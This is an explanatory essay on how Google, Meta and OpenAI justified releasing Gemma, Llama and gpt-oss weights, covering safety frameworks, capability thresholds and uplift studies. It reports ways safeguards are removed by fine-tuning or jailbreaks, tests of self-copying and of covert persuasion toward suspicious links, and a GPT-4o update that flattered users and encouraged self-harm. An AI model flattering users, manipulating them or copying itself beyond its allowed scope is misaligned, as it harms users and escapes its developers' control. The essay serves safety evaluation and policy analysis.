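# How Google, Meta and OpenAI Justified Releasing Open-Weight Models: Gemma, Llama and gpt-oss

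## What a developer gives up when it releases model weights

Google, Meta and OpenAI have each published language models that anyone can download and run on their own hardware. Google began releasing its Gemma family in February 2024. Meta's family was Llama until 2025, and in August 2026 the company released a smaller model, Muse Glimmer. OpenAI released two gpt-oss models in August 2025, its first such release since GPT-2 in 2019. A company cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, so it has to decide beforehand whether the release is safe enough. The three companies justified that decision differently. Google argued that Gemma is too weak to add much danger when stronger models already exist. Meta argued that Llama does not cause any of a defined set of catastrophes. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as harmful as possible and argued that the result still fell short of the company's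 own danger threshold.

### Weights, and who holds them

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts text well. After training, a fairly short program turns a user's words into numbers, runs them through the weights, and computes which piece of text should come next. Everything the model has learned is stored in the weights, including chemistry, programming, and the tendency to decline certain requests.

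The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a file, often not a very large one. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the larger gpt-oss model, with 116.8 billion parameters, at 60.8 GiB. The smaller one takes up 12.8 GiB and can run on a machine with 16 GB of memory.

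Most people who use a language model never have its weights. They type into an app, or their software sends requests through an API (an interface that lets one program call another), and the company's servers send text back. The weights stay on those servers. Bengio and colleagues list several levels of access in order of increasing openness: a model nobody outside can use, a model behind a single app, a model behind an API, an API that also lets customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples), and weights that anyone can download. A model at that last level is called an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters. The press often calls such models "open source", but that term usually implies a permissive licence, and a fully open release would also include the training data and code. Llama comes with neither the training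 code nor a permissive licence.

Publishing weights lets a small laboratory study a model it could never have afforded to train. Developers can adapt the model to a minority language or to medical note-taking, and users can keep sensitive data on their own computers. Both these benefits and the risks depend on people being able to use the model without the developer's involvement.

### Controls that end at release

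When a developer hosts a model on its own servers, it has several chances to stop someone who asks the model for help with a weapon. It may have checked who the customer is. It can filter both the question and the answer, search its records for a pattern of misuse, and close the account. If the model itself turns out to be faulty, the developer can patch or withdraw it for every user at once.

A downloaded model runs on the user's machine, so the developer cannot see how it is used or close the account of someone who misuses it. The developer can ship filters with the weights, which helps honest businesses that want them, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who has the model can trivially switch them off. The developer can also publish a corrected version, though nobody has to install it. A licence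 may forbid harmful uses, but it gives the developer no technical means of detecting them.

Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI models to show that a developer cannot withdraw a model once its weights are released. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do this for gpt-oss-120b, which was being downloaded over 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, when Casper and colleagues wrote. Hugging Face could delete the page, and Bengio and colleagues think such deletions significantly hinder casual malicious users. Deletion does little to stop a motivated person, who can find a stored or re-uploaded copy.

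Gemma has been downloaded even more. In August 2026, Farabet and Lacombe (2026) announced in *Inside the Gemmaverse* that the family had passed one billion downloads. Download counts are a poor guide to how many people use a model, since one company's servers may fetch the same file thousands of times, but they give some idea of how impractical a recall would be.

OpenAI acknowledges in the gpt-oss model card that attackers could modify the models "without the possibility for OpenAI to implement additional mitigations or to revoke access". It called the document a "model card" instead of its usual "system card" because other people would build the systems around gpt-oss, and some of them would have to add protections that OpenAI's own products already include.

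The developer also loses the records it would get from hosting the model itself, which could show that it had misjudged the danger. It depends on outsiders to discover such a mistake, and Casper and colleagues describe the spread and use of open-weight models as hard even for researchers to track. The developer therefore has little opportunity to correct the argument it made before release, and must rely on that argument almost entirely.

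### Safeguards that travel with the file

Some protection remains after a model is downloaded. After the main phase of training, developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests. This changes the weights, so downloaded copies are also trained to refuse. An ordinary user who downloads gpt-oss and asks it for illicit advice should get a refusal, much as a ChatGPT user would.

Anyone who has the weights can keep training the model. If a user fine-tunes it on examples in which it complies with requests it would normally refuse, the refusals weaken or disappear. Bengio and colleagues report that safeguards are generally much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. Attackers can also jailbreak hosted models by finding prompts that get around the refusals, and researchers have broken safeguards through companies' fine-tuning APIs. In those cases, though, the company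 still has its filters and records, and it can fix the weakness once it knows about it.

One competent person can strip a model of its safeguards and upload the result for everyone else. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many users have neither the skill nor a reason to do this, and their concern is with the highly motivated few. Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. The harm from image generators is already well documented, and modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Fine-tuning for harmless purposes can also weaken safeguards.

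Some releases have fewer safeguards to remove. Google DeepMind publishes Gemma 4 both as an instruction-tuned model, which has been trained to follow requests and behave as an assistant, and as a pre-trained model without that training.

Removing dangerous material from the training data is a sturdier safeguard, because an attacker then has to teach the model the knowledge as well as the willingness to help. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data in this way, with particular attention to hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering was ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training. Casper and colleagues cite successes in biology, but also a study that found one form of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. They conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that a developer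 can at most hope to make this laborious.

### Three questions about a release

When a company tries to show that its open-weight model is safe, "safe" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

A claim that an open-weight model is safe may mean that the model behaves well exactly as the developer publishes it, with its refusal training intact. Most safety testing in the industry checks this by putting harmful requests to the model and counting how often it complies. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemma 4 reports "minimal policy violations" in tests that covered areas including child sexual abuse material, hate speech, harassment and dangerous instructions. The testers left out any external safety filters, which is the right choice for a model whose users need not install one. But they still tested the model as Google trained it, so the results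 describe what an ordinary user will get and don't show what somebody could get out of the model after a week of fine-tuning.

What the model can do once someone has modified it is a separate question. An attacker will have removed the model's refusals, so testers have to measure its capabilities directly, such as whether it knows enough virology to correct a failed experiment or can break into a computer network. The results depend heavily on how hard the testers try, because a weak attempt to bring out a dangerous ability will make almost any model look safe. Bengio and colleagues hold that developers should not release weights without this testing, because bad actors can fine-tune models. OpenAI attempted it for gpt-oss by fine-tuning its own model for harm.

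Finally, a company may claim that the release adds little to what people can already do. This is a claim about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that of existing tools and models, rather than absolute risk, the total risk once the model is out. The below-frontier argument, which Google used for Gemma, is a marginal-risk claim that a model adds little danger because stronger models already exist. Its strength depends on which existing models the company means, since an attacker can do less with a stronger model available only through a guarded API than with one on Hugging Face. It also depends on the date, because a release that would have been alarming one year may be unremarkable the next. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks.

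In its model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI addresses questions close to all three. It considers whether the default model reached the company's danger threshold, whether an adversary could fine-tune the model to reach it, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. OpenAI answered no to each, but any one answer could have been different without changing the others. A model could refuse every harmful request and still hold expert knowledge of pathogens that a few days of training would make accessible. Another could be dangerous once modified but add little risk because an equally dangerous model had been available for months.

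### Safety frameworks and thresholds

The phrase "danger threshold" comes from safety frameworks, which most large AI developers now publish. In these documents, companies describe in advance how they will manage risks as their models become more capable. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Following the frameworks is mostly voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of the practices into law.

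Developers usually make a conditional promise in their safety frameworks. If tests show that a model has reached a given level of capability, the company will have certain safeguards in place before going further. Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a High level, at which a model significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm. OpenAI tracks this level in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Meta instead starts its framework from the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent and asks what part a model would play in causing one.

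Reaching a threshold need not prevent the launch of a hosted model. In 2025, several companies could not rule out that a new model would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, but released their models with additional safeguards. An open-weight developer can hardly do the same, because filters, monitoring and account bans do not come with the weights, and users can train away refusals. The threshold therefore works much more like a decision on whether to publish at all. This is why a company defending an open-weight release puts so much effort into showing that the model is below the threshold, and comparatively little into describing the protections around it. An error is also more serious for an open-weight developer, since a new method for drawing out a model's abilities may appear a year after the developer ran its tests.

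### The releases

The table below lists the models at issue, with Meta's closed Muse Spark for contrast. Google's *Gemma releases* log dates Gemma 4 to 31 March 2026, while its API changelog dates the launch to 2 April. *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) announced a laptop-sized version in June. In December, *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response* (Razzaq, 2026) reported on a version of Gemma 4 that predicts how cells respond to drugs. CellGemma shows that fine-tuning can give a general model specialist abilities in biology, which users want from open weights but which also worries critics.

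The licences have become less restrictive. Earlier Gemma and Llama models came with the companies' own terms, which restricted some uses. gpt-oss, Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer all carry Apache 2.0, a standard licence with almost no restrictions on commercial use or modified versions. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) notes that using this licence was a first for Meta, which kept its stronger model, Muse Spark, proprietary.

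| Model | Released | Parameters (billions) | Licence | Safety case or standard, in one line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | February 2024 | 2 and 7 | Gemma Terms of Use | Stronger models already exist, so it adds little danger |
| Gemma 2 | June 2024 | 9 and 27; 2 added in July | Gemma Terms of Use | Too weak to add serious risk |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | 8, 70 and 405 | Llama licence | Meta's general case for openness, before its 2025 standard |
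| Gemma 3 | March 2025 | 1, 4, 12 and 27 | Gemma Terms of Use | Too weak to add serious risk |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | 109 (Scout) and 400 (Maverick) | Llama licence | Meta's 2025 standard: must not uniquely enable a catastrophic outcome |
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | 21 and 117 | Apache 2.0 | Below High capability, even after fine-tuning for harm |
| Gemma 4 | April 2026 | Five sizes, from about 2 to 31 | Apache 2.0 | Benefits significantly outweigh foreseeable risks, in the words of El Abd, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), *Gemma 4 Technical Report* |
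| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Weights withheld | Proprietary | Closed: Meta keeps control of access |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | 30 | Apache 2.0 | Meta's standard since April 2026: must not substantially contribute to a catastrophic outcome |

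## Google's argument that Gemma is too weak to add serious risk

When Google released the first Gemma models in 2024, its researchers wrote in *Gemma* (Mesnard, Hardin and colleagues, 2024) that they emphasized safety because of the "irreversible nature of this release". They admitted that they could not stop bad actors from fine-tuning the models for malicious purposes, even though Google's terms of use prohibited it.

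Google published the weights anyway. Its reason, the original version of the below-frontier argument, was that people could already use larger and more capable systems. Mesnard and colleagues therefore expected Gemma to have "a negligible effect on the overall AI risk portfolio", and concluded that its value for research, auditing and product development outweighed the risks.

### The premises

Google added to this reasoning in later Gemma reports and in its Frontier Safety Framework. Put together, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

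1. Dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon or break into a network, follow general ability, so a weaker model is also a less dangerous one.
2. Gemma is weaker than Gemini, Google's main family of models, and weaker than other systems that people can already use.
3. When Google tested Gemma directly, it found little dangerous ability.
4. Publishing Gemma's weights therefore adds little risk.

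Google came closest to stating the link between general and dangerous ability in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). The report adopts the heuristic that once Google has thoroughly tested a stronger model, it often needs little further assurance about weaker ones. Under this heuristic, if Google has tested Gemini and found it safe enough, it need not repeat every test on Gemma.

Google has changed which systems it compares Gemma with. In the first report it counted any larger system that people could reach, including models behind a guarded API. *Gemma 2* (Riviere, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) narrowed this to "larger and more powerful open models", and Google kept nearly the same wording for Gemma 3. The narrower comparison is fairer, since a guarded API limits what an attacker can do with a stronger model. It also makes Google's argument depend on what its competitors have already published.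 Meta later reasoned similarly about Muse Glimmer.

The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* does not claim that releasing the model has a negligible effect on risk. Google still commits to sharing models only when it is confident that the benefits significantly outweigh the foreseeable risks, but it no longer cites Gemma's weakness as a reason for that confidence. It is unclear whether Google has abandoned the argument or only stopped stating it. Google's current safety framework still relies on much of the same reasoning.

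### What Google tested in each generation

For the first Gemma models, Google published scores on public benchmarks for toxic language, social bias and truthfulness. In their section on responsible deployment, Mesnard and colleagues reported no results on weapons knowledge or hacking, and no test of a version fine-tuned for harm. They acknowledged that nobody had yet defined the harms of open models well or established a framework for evaluating them. They wrote that Google might try longer testing, staggered releases or other ways of giving access as capabilities advanced.

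Google tested Gemma 2 much more thoroughly. It ran the instruction-tuned 27-billion-parameter model through several tests of dangerous capabilities and published the results beside those of two or three Gemini models, depending on the test. The hacking tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a simulated server and retrieve secret information. Gemma 2 solved 34 of the 76 challenges in the easiest set, compared with 28 for Gemini 1.0 Ultra and 62 for the newer Gemini 1.5 Pro. On 13 harder challenges that Google wrote, Gemma 2 solved one, while the Gemini models solved three and four. None of the three models solved any of the 13 challenges based on Hack the Box, a hacking training site.

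Riviere and colleagues also tested whether the model could find security flaws in code. Like earlier models, it performed close to chance on most of the datasets. On the SecretPatch dataset it scored 72%, compared with 74% for Gemini 1.0 Ultra and 67% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Google then tested self-proliferation, an AI agent's ability to copy itself to other machines and acquire the computing power to keep running. Gemma 2 completed none of the ten tasks, not even the easiest, installing a Bitcoin wallet. It did complete 22 of the 45 intermediate steps, compared with 16 for Gemini 1.0 Ultra and 25 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google also measured how much information a human expert would have to supply for the model to finish every task. Gemma 2 would have needed 12,462 bits, compared with 11,046 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

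Google tested Gemma 2's persuasiveness on human participants. In one test, participants and the model role-played friends catching up after a long time, and 80% of participants reported a personal connection with Gemma 2, nearly the same share as for Gemini 1.5 Pro. In another, the model had a secret goal, and it persuaded 34% of participants to click a suspicious link and 11% to run obscure code in their browser. Google attributed these rates partly to the trusted setting of a paid study. Gemma 2 was much worse than human persuaders at convincing people of false answers to factual questions.

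Google tested Gemma's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons with multiple-choice questions. Riviere and colleagues described that knowledge as low but gave no scores. A multiple-choice test is also weak evidence of whether a model can help someone carry out a laboratory procedure, which is a different and probably more dangerous skill.

Google applied its heuristic to Gemma 3 by running what it called a streamlined set of evaluations and reserving in-depth testing for models that might pose heightened risk. It repeated the multiple-choice test of CBRN knowledge because Gemma 3 had improved at science and mathematics, and again described the model's knowledge as low without giving scores. The safety section of the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* has no results for hacking, self-proliferation or persuasion.

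For Gemma 4, Google published results only for content safety tests, in which it found minimal policy violations. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* has no CBRN or hacking scores. In the model card, Google DeepMind claimed that Gemma 4 "undergoes the same rigorous safety evaluations as our proprietary Gemini models". Those evaluations may well include dangerous capabilities, but if so, Google did not publish Gemma's results in the model card. On its *Gemma 4* product page, the company made a similar claim about "infrastructure security protocols", which concern how it secures its systems and have little bearing on what the model can do.

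| Model | Dangerous capabilities with published results | Version tested | Main result | Version fine-tuned for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | None in the section on responsible deployment | Instruction-tuned, on toxicity, bias and truthfulness | No relevant scores | None reported |
| Gemma 2 | Hacking, finding code flaws, self-proliferation, persuasion, CBRN knowledge | Instruction-tuned, mainly the 27B model | 45% of the easiest hacking challenges; no self-proliferation task; CBRN knowledge "low" | None reported |
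| Gemma 3 | CBRN knowledge | Instruction-tuned | "Low", without scores | None reported |
| Gemma 4 | None | As Google trained it, without external filters | "Minimal policy violations" | None reported |

Google's published evidence on dangerous capabilities has therefore shrunk since Gemma 2, while the models have become much stronger. The evidence for Gemma 2 supports the claim of low danger fairly well, at least for the model as released. For Gemma 4, readers have to infer low danger from tests on other models.

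### What the Frontier Safety Framework requires

Google DeepMind published version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024, three months after the first Gemma release. It covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. Google DeepMind published the current version, 3.1, on 17 April 2026, about two weeks after Gemma 4 launched and before the 12-billion-parameter version came out in June.

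Google builds the Framework around Critical Capability Levels. To set one, Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then works out the minimum capabilities the model would need. The levels for misuse cover CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Other levels cover machine-learning research and misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend). In version 3.1, Google added Tracked Capability Levels, which cover significant but less extreme risks that arise at lower levels of capability. These apply to CBRN weapons, machine-learning research and misalignment.

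Google assesses a new frontier model against these levels before first deploying it externally, except for some low-risk deployments, such as those to a few trusted testers. It runs "early warning evaluations" and sets alert thresholds meant to show when a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

Google DeepMind's rules are looser for models like Gemma that are not on the frontier. It wrote that it "may" check such models for material changes in capability, to decide whether they need a full assessment. The checks consider a model's origin, size, input types and general benchmark scores. Google thus uses general ability to decide whether to look for dangerous ability, which makes sense only if the two rise together.

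If an assessment finds that a model has reached none of the Critical Capability Levels, Google treats the risk as acceptable, whether the model is open or closed. The Framework's explicit provision for open weights concerns models that have reached a level. For a misuse level, Google normally requires that its safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable and that it protects the weights adequately against theft. It can waive the requirement to protect the weights if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". So Google has not ruled out publishing the weights of a model that reaches one of these levels.

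Such a release would still have to meet the requirement about remaining risk. That would be difficult with safeguards alone, because access to weights "allows removal of most safeguards", as Google DeepMind (2025) acknowledged when explaining why it wanted tighter security for its models. But Google can also consider other publicly available models. Google DeepMind reasoned that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, its own deployment probably adds little marginal risk. The below-frontier argument could therefore help to justify releasing a model even after it had crossed the danger threshold.

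Google makes these judgments itself. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new lower levels but found that Google still relied on internal judgment with limited external accountability. That matters more for Gemma than for Gemini because Google cannot undo a poor decision to publish weights.

### A weak model with a strong speciality

Dangerous capabilities tend to rise with general ability. A model that reasons poorly will struggle to plan a cyberattack, and one that cannot follow a scientific argument will be little help to someone working with pathogens. Google's hacking results fit this pattern. Gemini 1.5 Pro did far better than Gemma 2, which did far better than CodeGemma, a smaller and older model for programming.

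Some results for Gemma 2 fit Google's argument less well. The model was generally weaker than Gemini 1.5 Pro, but it scored five points higher on SecretPatch, and more participants in the role-play test wanted to speak to it again (75% against 70%). These differences are small and some may be noise, but they suggest that a model that is weaker overall isn't necessarily weaker at every task.

Fine-tuning can create much larger differences. The drug-response model CellGemma is a harmless example, but someone with the right data could train Gemma in a dangerous field instead. The resulting model might still be mediocre at mathematics, translation and most other tasks, so its average benchmark score would be a poor measure of the danger.

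OpenAI has published some direct evidence on this, though for its own model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to do as well as possible on tasks related to creating biological threats. Its scores on many biology benchmarks rose substantially, partly because it stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. The researchers had expected gains in the specific areas they targeted but little change in general ability, since gpt-oss had already been trained extensively.

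Even after training on data made for the purpose, gpt-oss remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. A small model can probably improve less at such a task than a large one, so Google can reasonably argue that Gemma's general weakness limits how dangerous fine-tuning could make it. But to support that argument, Google would need to know roughly how much fine-tuning could improve Gemma, and none of the four Gemma reports gives an estimate.

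The comparison with larger open models leaves out a drawback of Gemma's small size, which is that more people can run it. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, a compressed copy of the 31-billion-parameter model needs 19.2 gigabytes of memory, and Google DeepMind advertises the larger Gemma 4 models as optimised for consumer graphics cards. The open models that rank just above Gemma 4 31B have 744 billion parameters or more. Someone with one good computer could run Gemma and perhaps fine-tune it, but would need far more hardware for the others. The existence of a stronger open model may therefore make little practical difference to that person.

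### How far below the frontier Gemma is

"Below the frontier" describes a model's position relative to the best models of the time, and both can improve quickly. Google's benchmark scores show how much Gemma has improved. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* gives scores for several Gemini models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult, graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge and reasoning. Google published Gemma 4's scores on the same tests a little over a year later.

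| Model | Date | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | 59.1% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | February 2025 | 64.7% | 79.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | 42.4% | 67.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | April 2026 | 58.6% | 69.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 | 84.3% | 85.2% |

When Google released Gemma 3, it was clearly weaker than the company's leading Gemini models, as Google claimed. It scored well below Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Pro on both tests. On the science questions, it scored 42.4%, below even the 51.0% of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model, although the two were almost level on MMLU-Pro.

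About a year later, Gemma 4 31B scored nearly 20 points higher than Gemini 2.0 Pro. Google released the experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Pro in February 2025, so on this test an open-weight Gemma overtook one of Google's leading closed models within about fourteen months. The lead is large enough that Gemma may have caught up sooner. Even Gemma 4 E4B, which Google designed for devices such as phones, scored within a point of Gemini 1.5 Pro on the science questions.

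Google ran Gemma 4 in its thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. This usually raises scores on difficult questions, so it probably accounts for some of the improvement over Gemini 2.0 Pro. The mode still belongs in a safety comparison because anyone who downloads Gemma 4 gets it. The test conditions otherwise look similar, since Google reported the same 42.4% for Gemma 3 27B in both reports.

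Gemma 4 also comes fairly close to the best current models in human preference ratings. On Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one, Gemma 4 31B had a rating of 1451 in June 2026, and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5, had 1508. Under the Elo rating system that Arena uses, a 57-point lead means Fable 5 should win about 58% of comparisons between the two. These ratings reflect ordinary conversations more than difficult technical work, where the gap may be much wider. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, Gemma 4 31B answered only 19.5% correctly without a search tool.

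Google's marketing fits awkwardly with its argument that Gemma is too weak to add serious risk. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* credits the models in its introduction with "frontier-level performance on highly complex reasoning tasks". This claim appeals to developers, and Google presumably means that the models are strong for their size. But Google can hardly make it while also reassuring safety researchers that Gemma is far behind frontier models.

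Google could reply that the best models have improved too. Gemini has advanced since early 2025, other companies have released stronger open models, and a release in 2026 should be compared with what people could use in 2026. That is a fair defence of a claim about marginal risk, but it does not show that Gemma is below a Critical Capability Level, because Google defines those levels by what a model can do, regardless of its competitors. If the best models become dangerous enough, a model well behind them could still reach a Critical Capability Level.

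### When Gemini approaches a critical level

Google's heuristic works best when a stronger model has passed the relevant test comfortably. If a Gemini model is below a Critical Capability Level even without its safeguards, and Gemma is weaker than that model in the same field, then the released version of Gemma is below the level too. But if Gemini has reached the level, a weaker Gemma could still be just above it or far below it, so Google would have to test Gemma itself.

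Google evaluated Gemini 2.0 under the Framework, but it can no longer treat that model as a stronger stand-in for Gemma, since Gemma 4 31B outscored Gemini 2.0 Pro on both general benchmarks. It would need results from a later Gemini model, and those are less reassuring.

Google published some of those results in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), which assessed Gemini 2.5 Pro against CBRN Uplift Level 1. A model reaches this level if it can significantly help someone with few resources carry out scientific procedures that have both peaceful and harmful uses, substantially increasing that person's ability to cause a mass-casualty event. Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached this level, but found that its accurate and detailed technical capabilities could lower barriers for such people at several stages of some routes to harm.

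This result was reassuring, but it was not a comfortable pass. Google based it on its own multiple-choice tests and open-ended questions about biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but did not run the open-ended assessment for chemical weapons. If Gemma 4 is somewhat weaker than Gemini 2.5 Pro in these fields, it is presumably below the level as released. Whether it would stay there after somebody fine-tuned it depends on how far below the level it started and how much they could improve it, and Google has published neither figure.

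The Framework's alert thresholds leave some room for a model to improve before it reaches a critical level. When a Gemini model passes a threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close it is to the critical level and plans a response, usually centred on safeguards. If the model is far from that level, Google may simply adjust the threshold. In either case, the model is still on Google's servers, and the company can add protections before it releases a more capable version.

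Google does not have that time with an open-weight model, because other people can keep improving their copies. An alert for Gemini should therefore make Google more cautious about publishing any Gemma model of similar ability, even if Gemini has not reached the critical level. In the Framework's sections on risk assessment and acceptance, Google sets no wider margin for models whose weights it intends to publish.

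Google has also disclosed more about Gemini. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), a separate document issued in November 2025, assessed what was then Google's newest model against the Framework. Google built Gemma 4 from the same research and technology, but its report on Gemma 4 covered the Framework in one sentence, where Google stated that it had upheld its commitments and cited the 2024 announcement of the original version.

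### OpenAI's objection to testing the released version

OpenAI criticised this kind of safety testing in its research on gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues wrote that developers of recent open-weight models had estimated possible harms by reporting how often the models refused unsafe requests, and cited a 2024 Gemma report and Meta's Llama 3 report as examples. They considered such tests useful but saw "one key flaw" in them. The tests measured only the released version, but a determined attacker would fine-tune the model, either to stop it refusing or to make it better at causing harm.

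Testing only the released version of a model can make it look less capable than it is. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss on a set of written questions about planning biological attacks, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI fine-tuned it, the model scored above the human experts.

OpenAI's objection is only partly fair to the 2024 Gemma reports. Riviere and colleagues did much more than count refusals. They tested whether Gemma 2 could hack a server or copy itself to another machine, and removing a model's refusals will not help it do these things if it lacks the skill. Their CBRN questions also measured knowledge. But they ran the tests on instruction-tuned models and reported no attempt to improve the models' dangerous abilities through training, so OpenAI's broader point about fine-tuning still applies.

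OpenAI's criticism fits Google's later reports better than those on the 2024 models. For Gemma 3, Google relied mainly on counting policy violations and kept one knowledge test. For Gemma 4, released about eight months after the criticism appeared, it published only the violation results. Google explained in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* that it had tested without safety filters to get an accurate picture of "the model's inherent capabilities and behaviors", but it had kept the refusal training in place.

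The Gemma 4 report does not answer the objection directly, but Google's documents contain parts of a reply. One is that Google filtered the training data for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 to make harmful output less likely from both the pre-trained and the fine-tuned versions. This might help against an attacker, since a model cannot easily output information that was not in its training data. But Google described the filtering as a general safety measure, and did not report how much hazardous scientific material it had removed or how quickly fine-tuning could restore the missing knowledge.

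As part of this argument, Google also noted in both reports that it had not yet received any report of malicious use of Gemma, and it promised to investigate if it did. That is mildly encouraging after many downloads, but it is weak evidence because Google cannot see how people use their copies.

Google's best reply is probably its heuristic about stronger models. In its early warning evaluations, it tries to give models suitable tools and extra computing time to see what a capable user could get out of them. Google DeepMind also accepts that outsiders may try harder than its own testers to draw out dangerous abilities, and that its evaluations therefore need to be conservative. If a much stronger Gemini model stayed well below a critical level under those conditions, one might reasonably expect a fine-tuned Gemma to stay below it too. This was a plausible defence of Gemma 2 and Gemma 3,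 but it is harder to make for Gemma 4, which is closer in capability to the Gemini models it would be compared with. Google could strengthen the defence considerably by fine-tuning Gemma for harm and publishing the scores.

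## Meta's thresholds defined by catastrophic outcomes

Meta assessed whether its model could help someone cause one of a few defined catastrophes, whereas Google judged Gemma mainly by comparing it with other models. Under Meta's approach, even a very capable Llama model may be safe to release if its abilities would not enable one of those catastrophes.

This kind of argument suits a developer whose model is close to the best available, because that developer can hardly claim the model is too weak to matter. Meta was in that position with Llama 3.1. *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, a Meta study (Wan, Nikolaidis et al., 2024), tested several leading models on small hacking exercises. The largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, came first, about 23% ahead of GPT-4 Turbo.

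### Uplift studies before the framework

Meta had not yet published a safety framework when it released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, but it had already tried to measure whether the model helped people do harm. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the paper that accompanied the release, describes two uplift studies, which compare how well people do at a harmful task with and without the model. These studies test whether a model helps people do harm more directly than the multiple-choice tests Google used for Gemma.

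For its cyberattack study, Meta recruited 62 of its employees. Half were experts in offensive security (attacking systems to find their weaknesses), and half had technical backgrounds but no such expertise. Each person spent an hour on a simulated attack using only the internet, then an hour on a different attack of similar difficulty using Llama 3 405B as well. Wan and colleagues divided the attacks into phases, from scanning the network to gaining higher privileges on a machine, and recorded how many phases each person finished and how quickly.

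With Llama, the novices finished 22% more phases on average and saved about nine minutes on each. The experts finished 6% fewer phases, though they were nearly two minutes faster. Neither difference in phases completed was statistically significant, and no novice completed a whole attack in either session.

Meta accurately reported this as no significant uplift, but that is easy to misread as no uplift. Results varied so much from person to person that the study could have detected only a large effect, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge. The novices' 22% gain may be noise, or it may be a real gain that 31 people were too few to confirm. Everyone used Llama second, so practice may explain some of the improvement. But some participants may have been short of time in the second session, and some hesitated to interrupt the model's long answers, so the study may have understated the benefit.

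The second study concerned chemical and biological weapons. Meta gave teams of two six hours to plan a fictitious attack, including how they would acquire, produce, weaponize and deliver an agent. Some teams had no formal training, and others had some training and practical experience. The control teams could use only the internet, while the rest also had Llama 3. Meta connected the model to web search, tools for running code and a library of hundreds of relevant scientific papers.

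Specialists then scored each plan for scientific accuracy, detail, avoidance of detection and probability of success. To reduce bias, they used a Delphi process, in which experts typically revise their ratings over several rounds after seeing their peers' views. The teams with Llama did not do significantly better, either overall or when Meta analysed the two model sizes and the two kinds of weapon separately. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk of increasing the danger of such attacks.

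This study was better designed than the one on hacking because it had a separate control group and Meta had checked in advance that the sample was large enough. But Meta gave neither the number of teams nor their scores, so readers cannot tell how large an uplift the study might have missed. Meta also did not say whether the teams used a version of Llama with its refusals removed. If Llama refused to answer some of their questions, the study understated what an attacker could get from the model after fine-tuning it. The teams also only wrote plans, so the study did not measure the laboratory skills needed to carry them out.

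Meta did remove the refusals for at least one of its tests. Wan and colleagues used a "helpful-only" version of Llama, without the usual safety training, to test how well it could write messages that trick a particular person into opening a malicious file. Human graders gave Llama 3 405B an average of 2.62 out of 5 for persuasiveness, compared with 2.90 for GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI's later complaint that the Llama 3 report estimated harm by counting refusals therefore applies to only part of Meta's testing.

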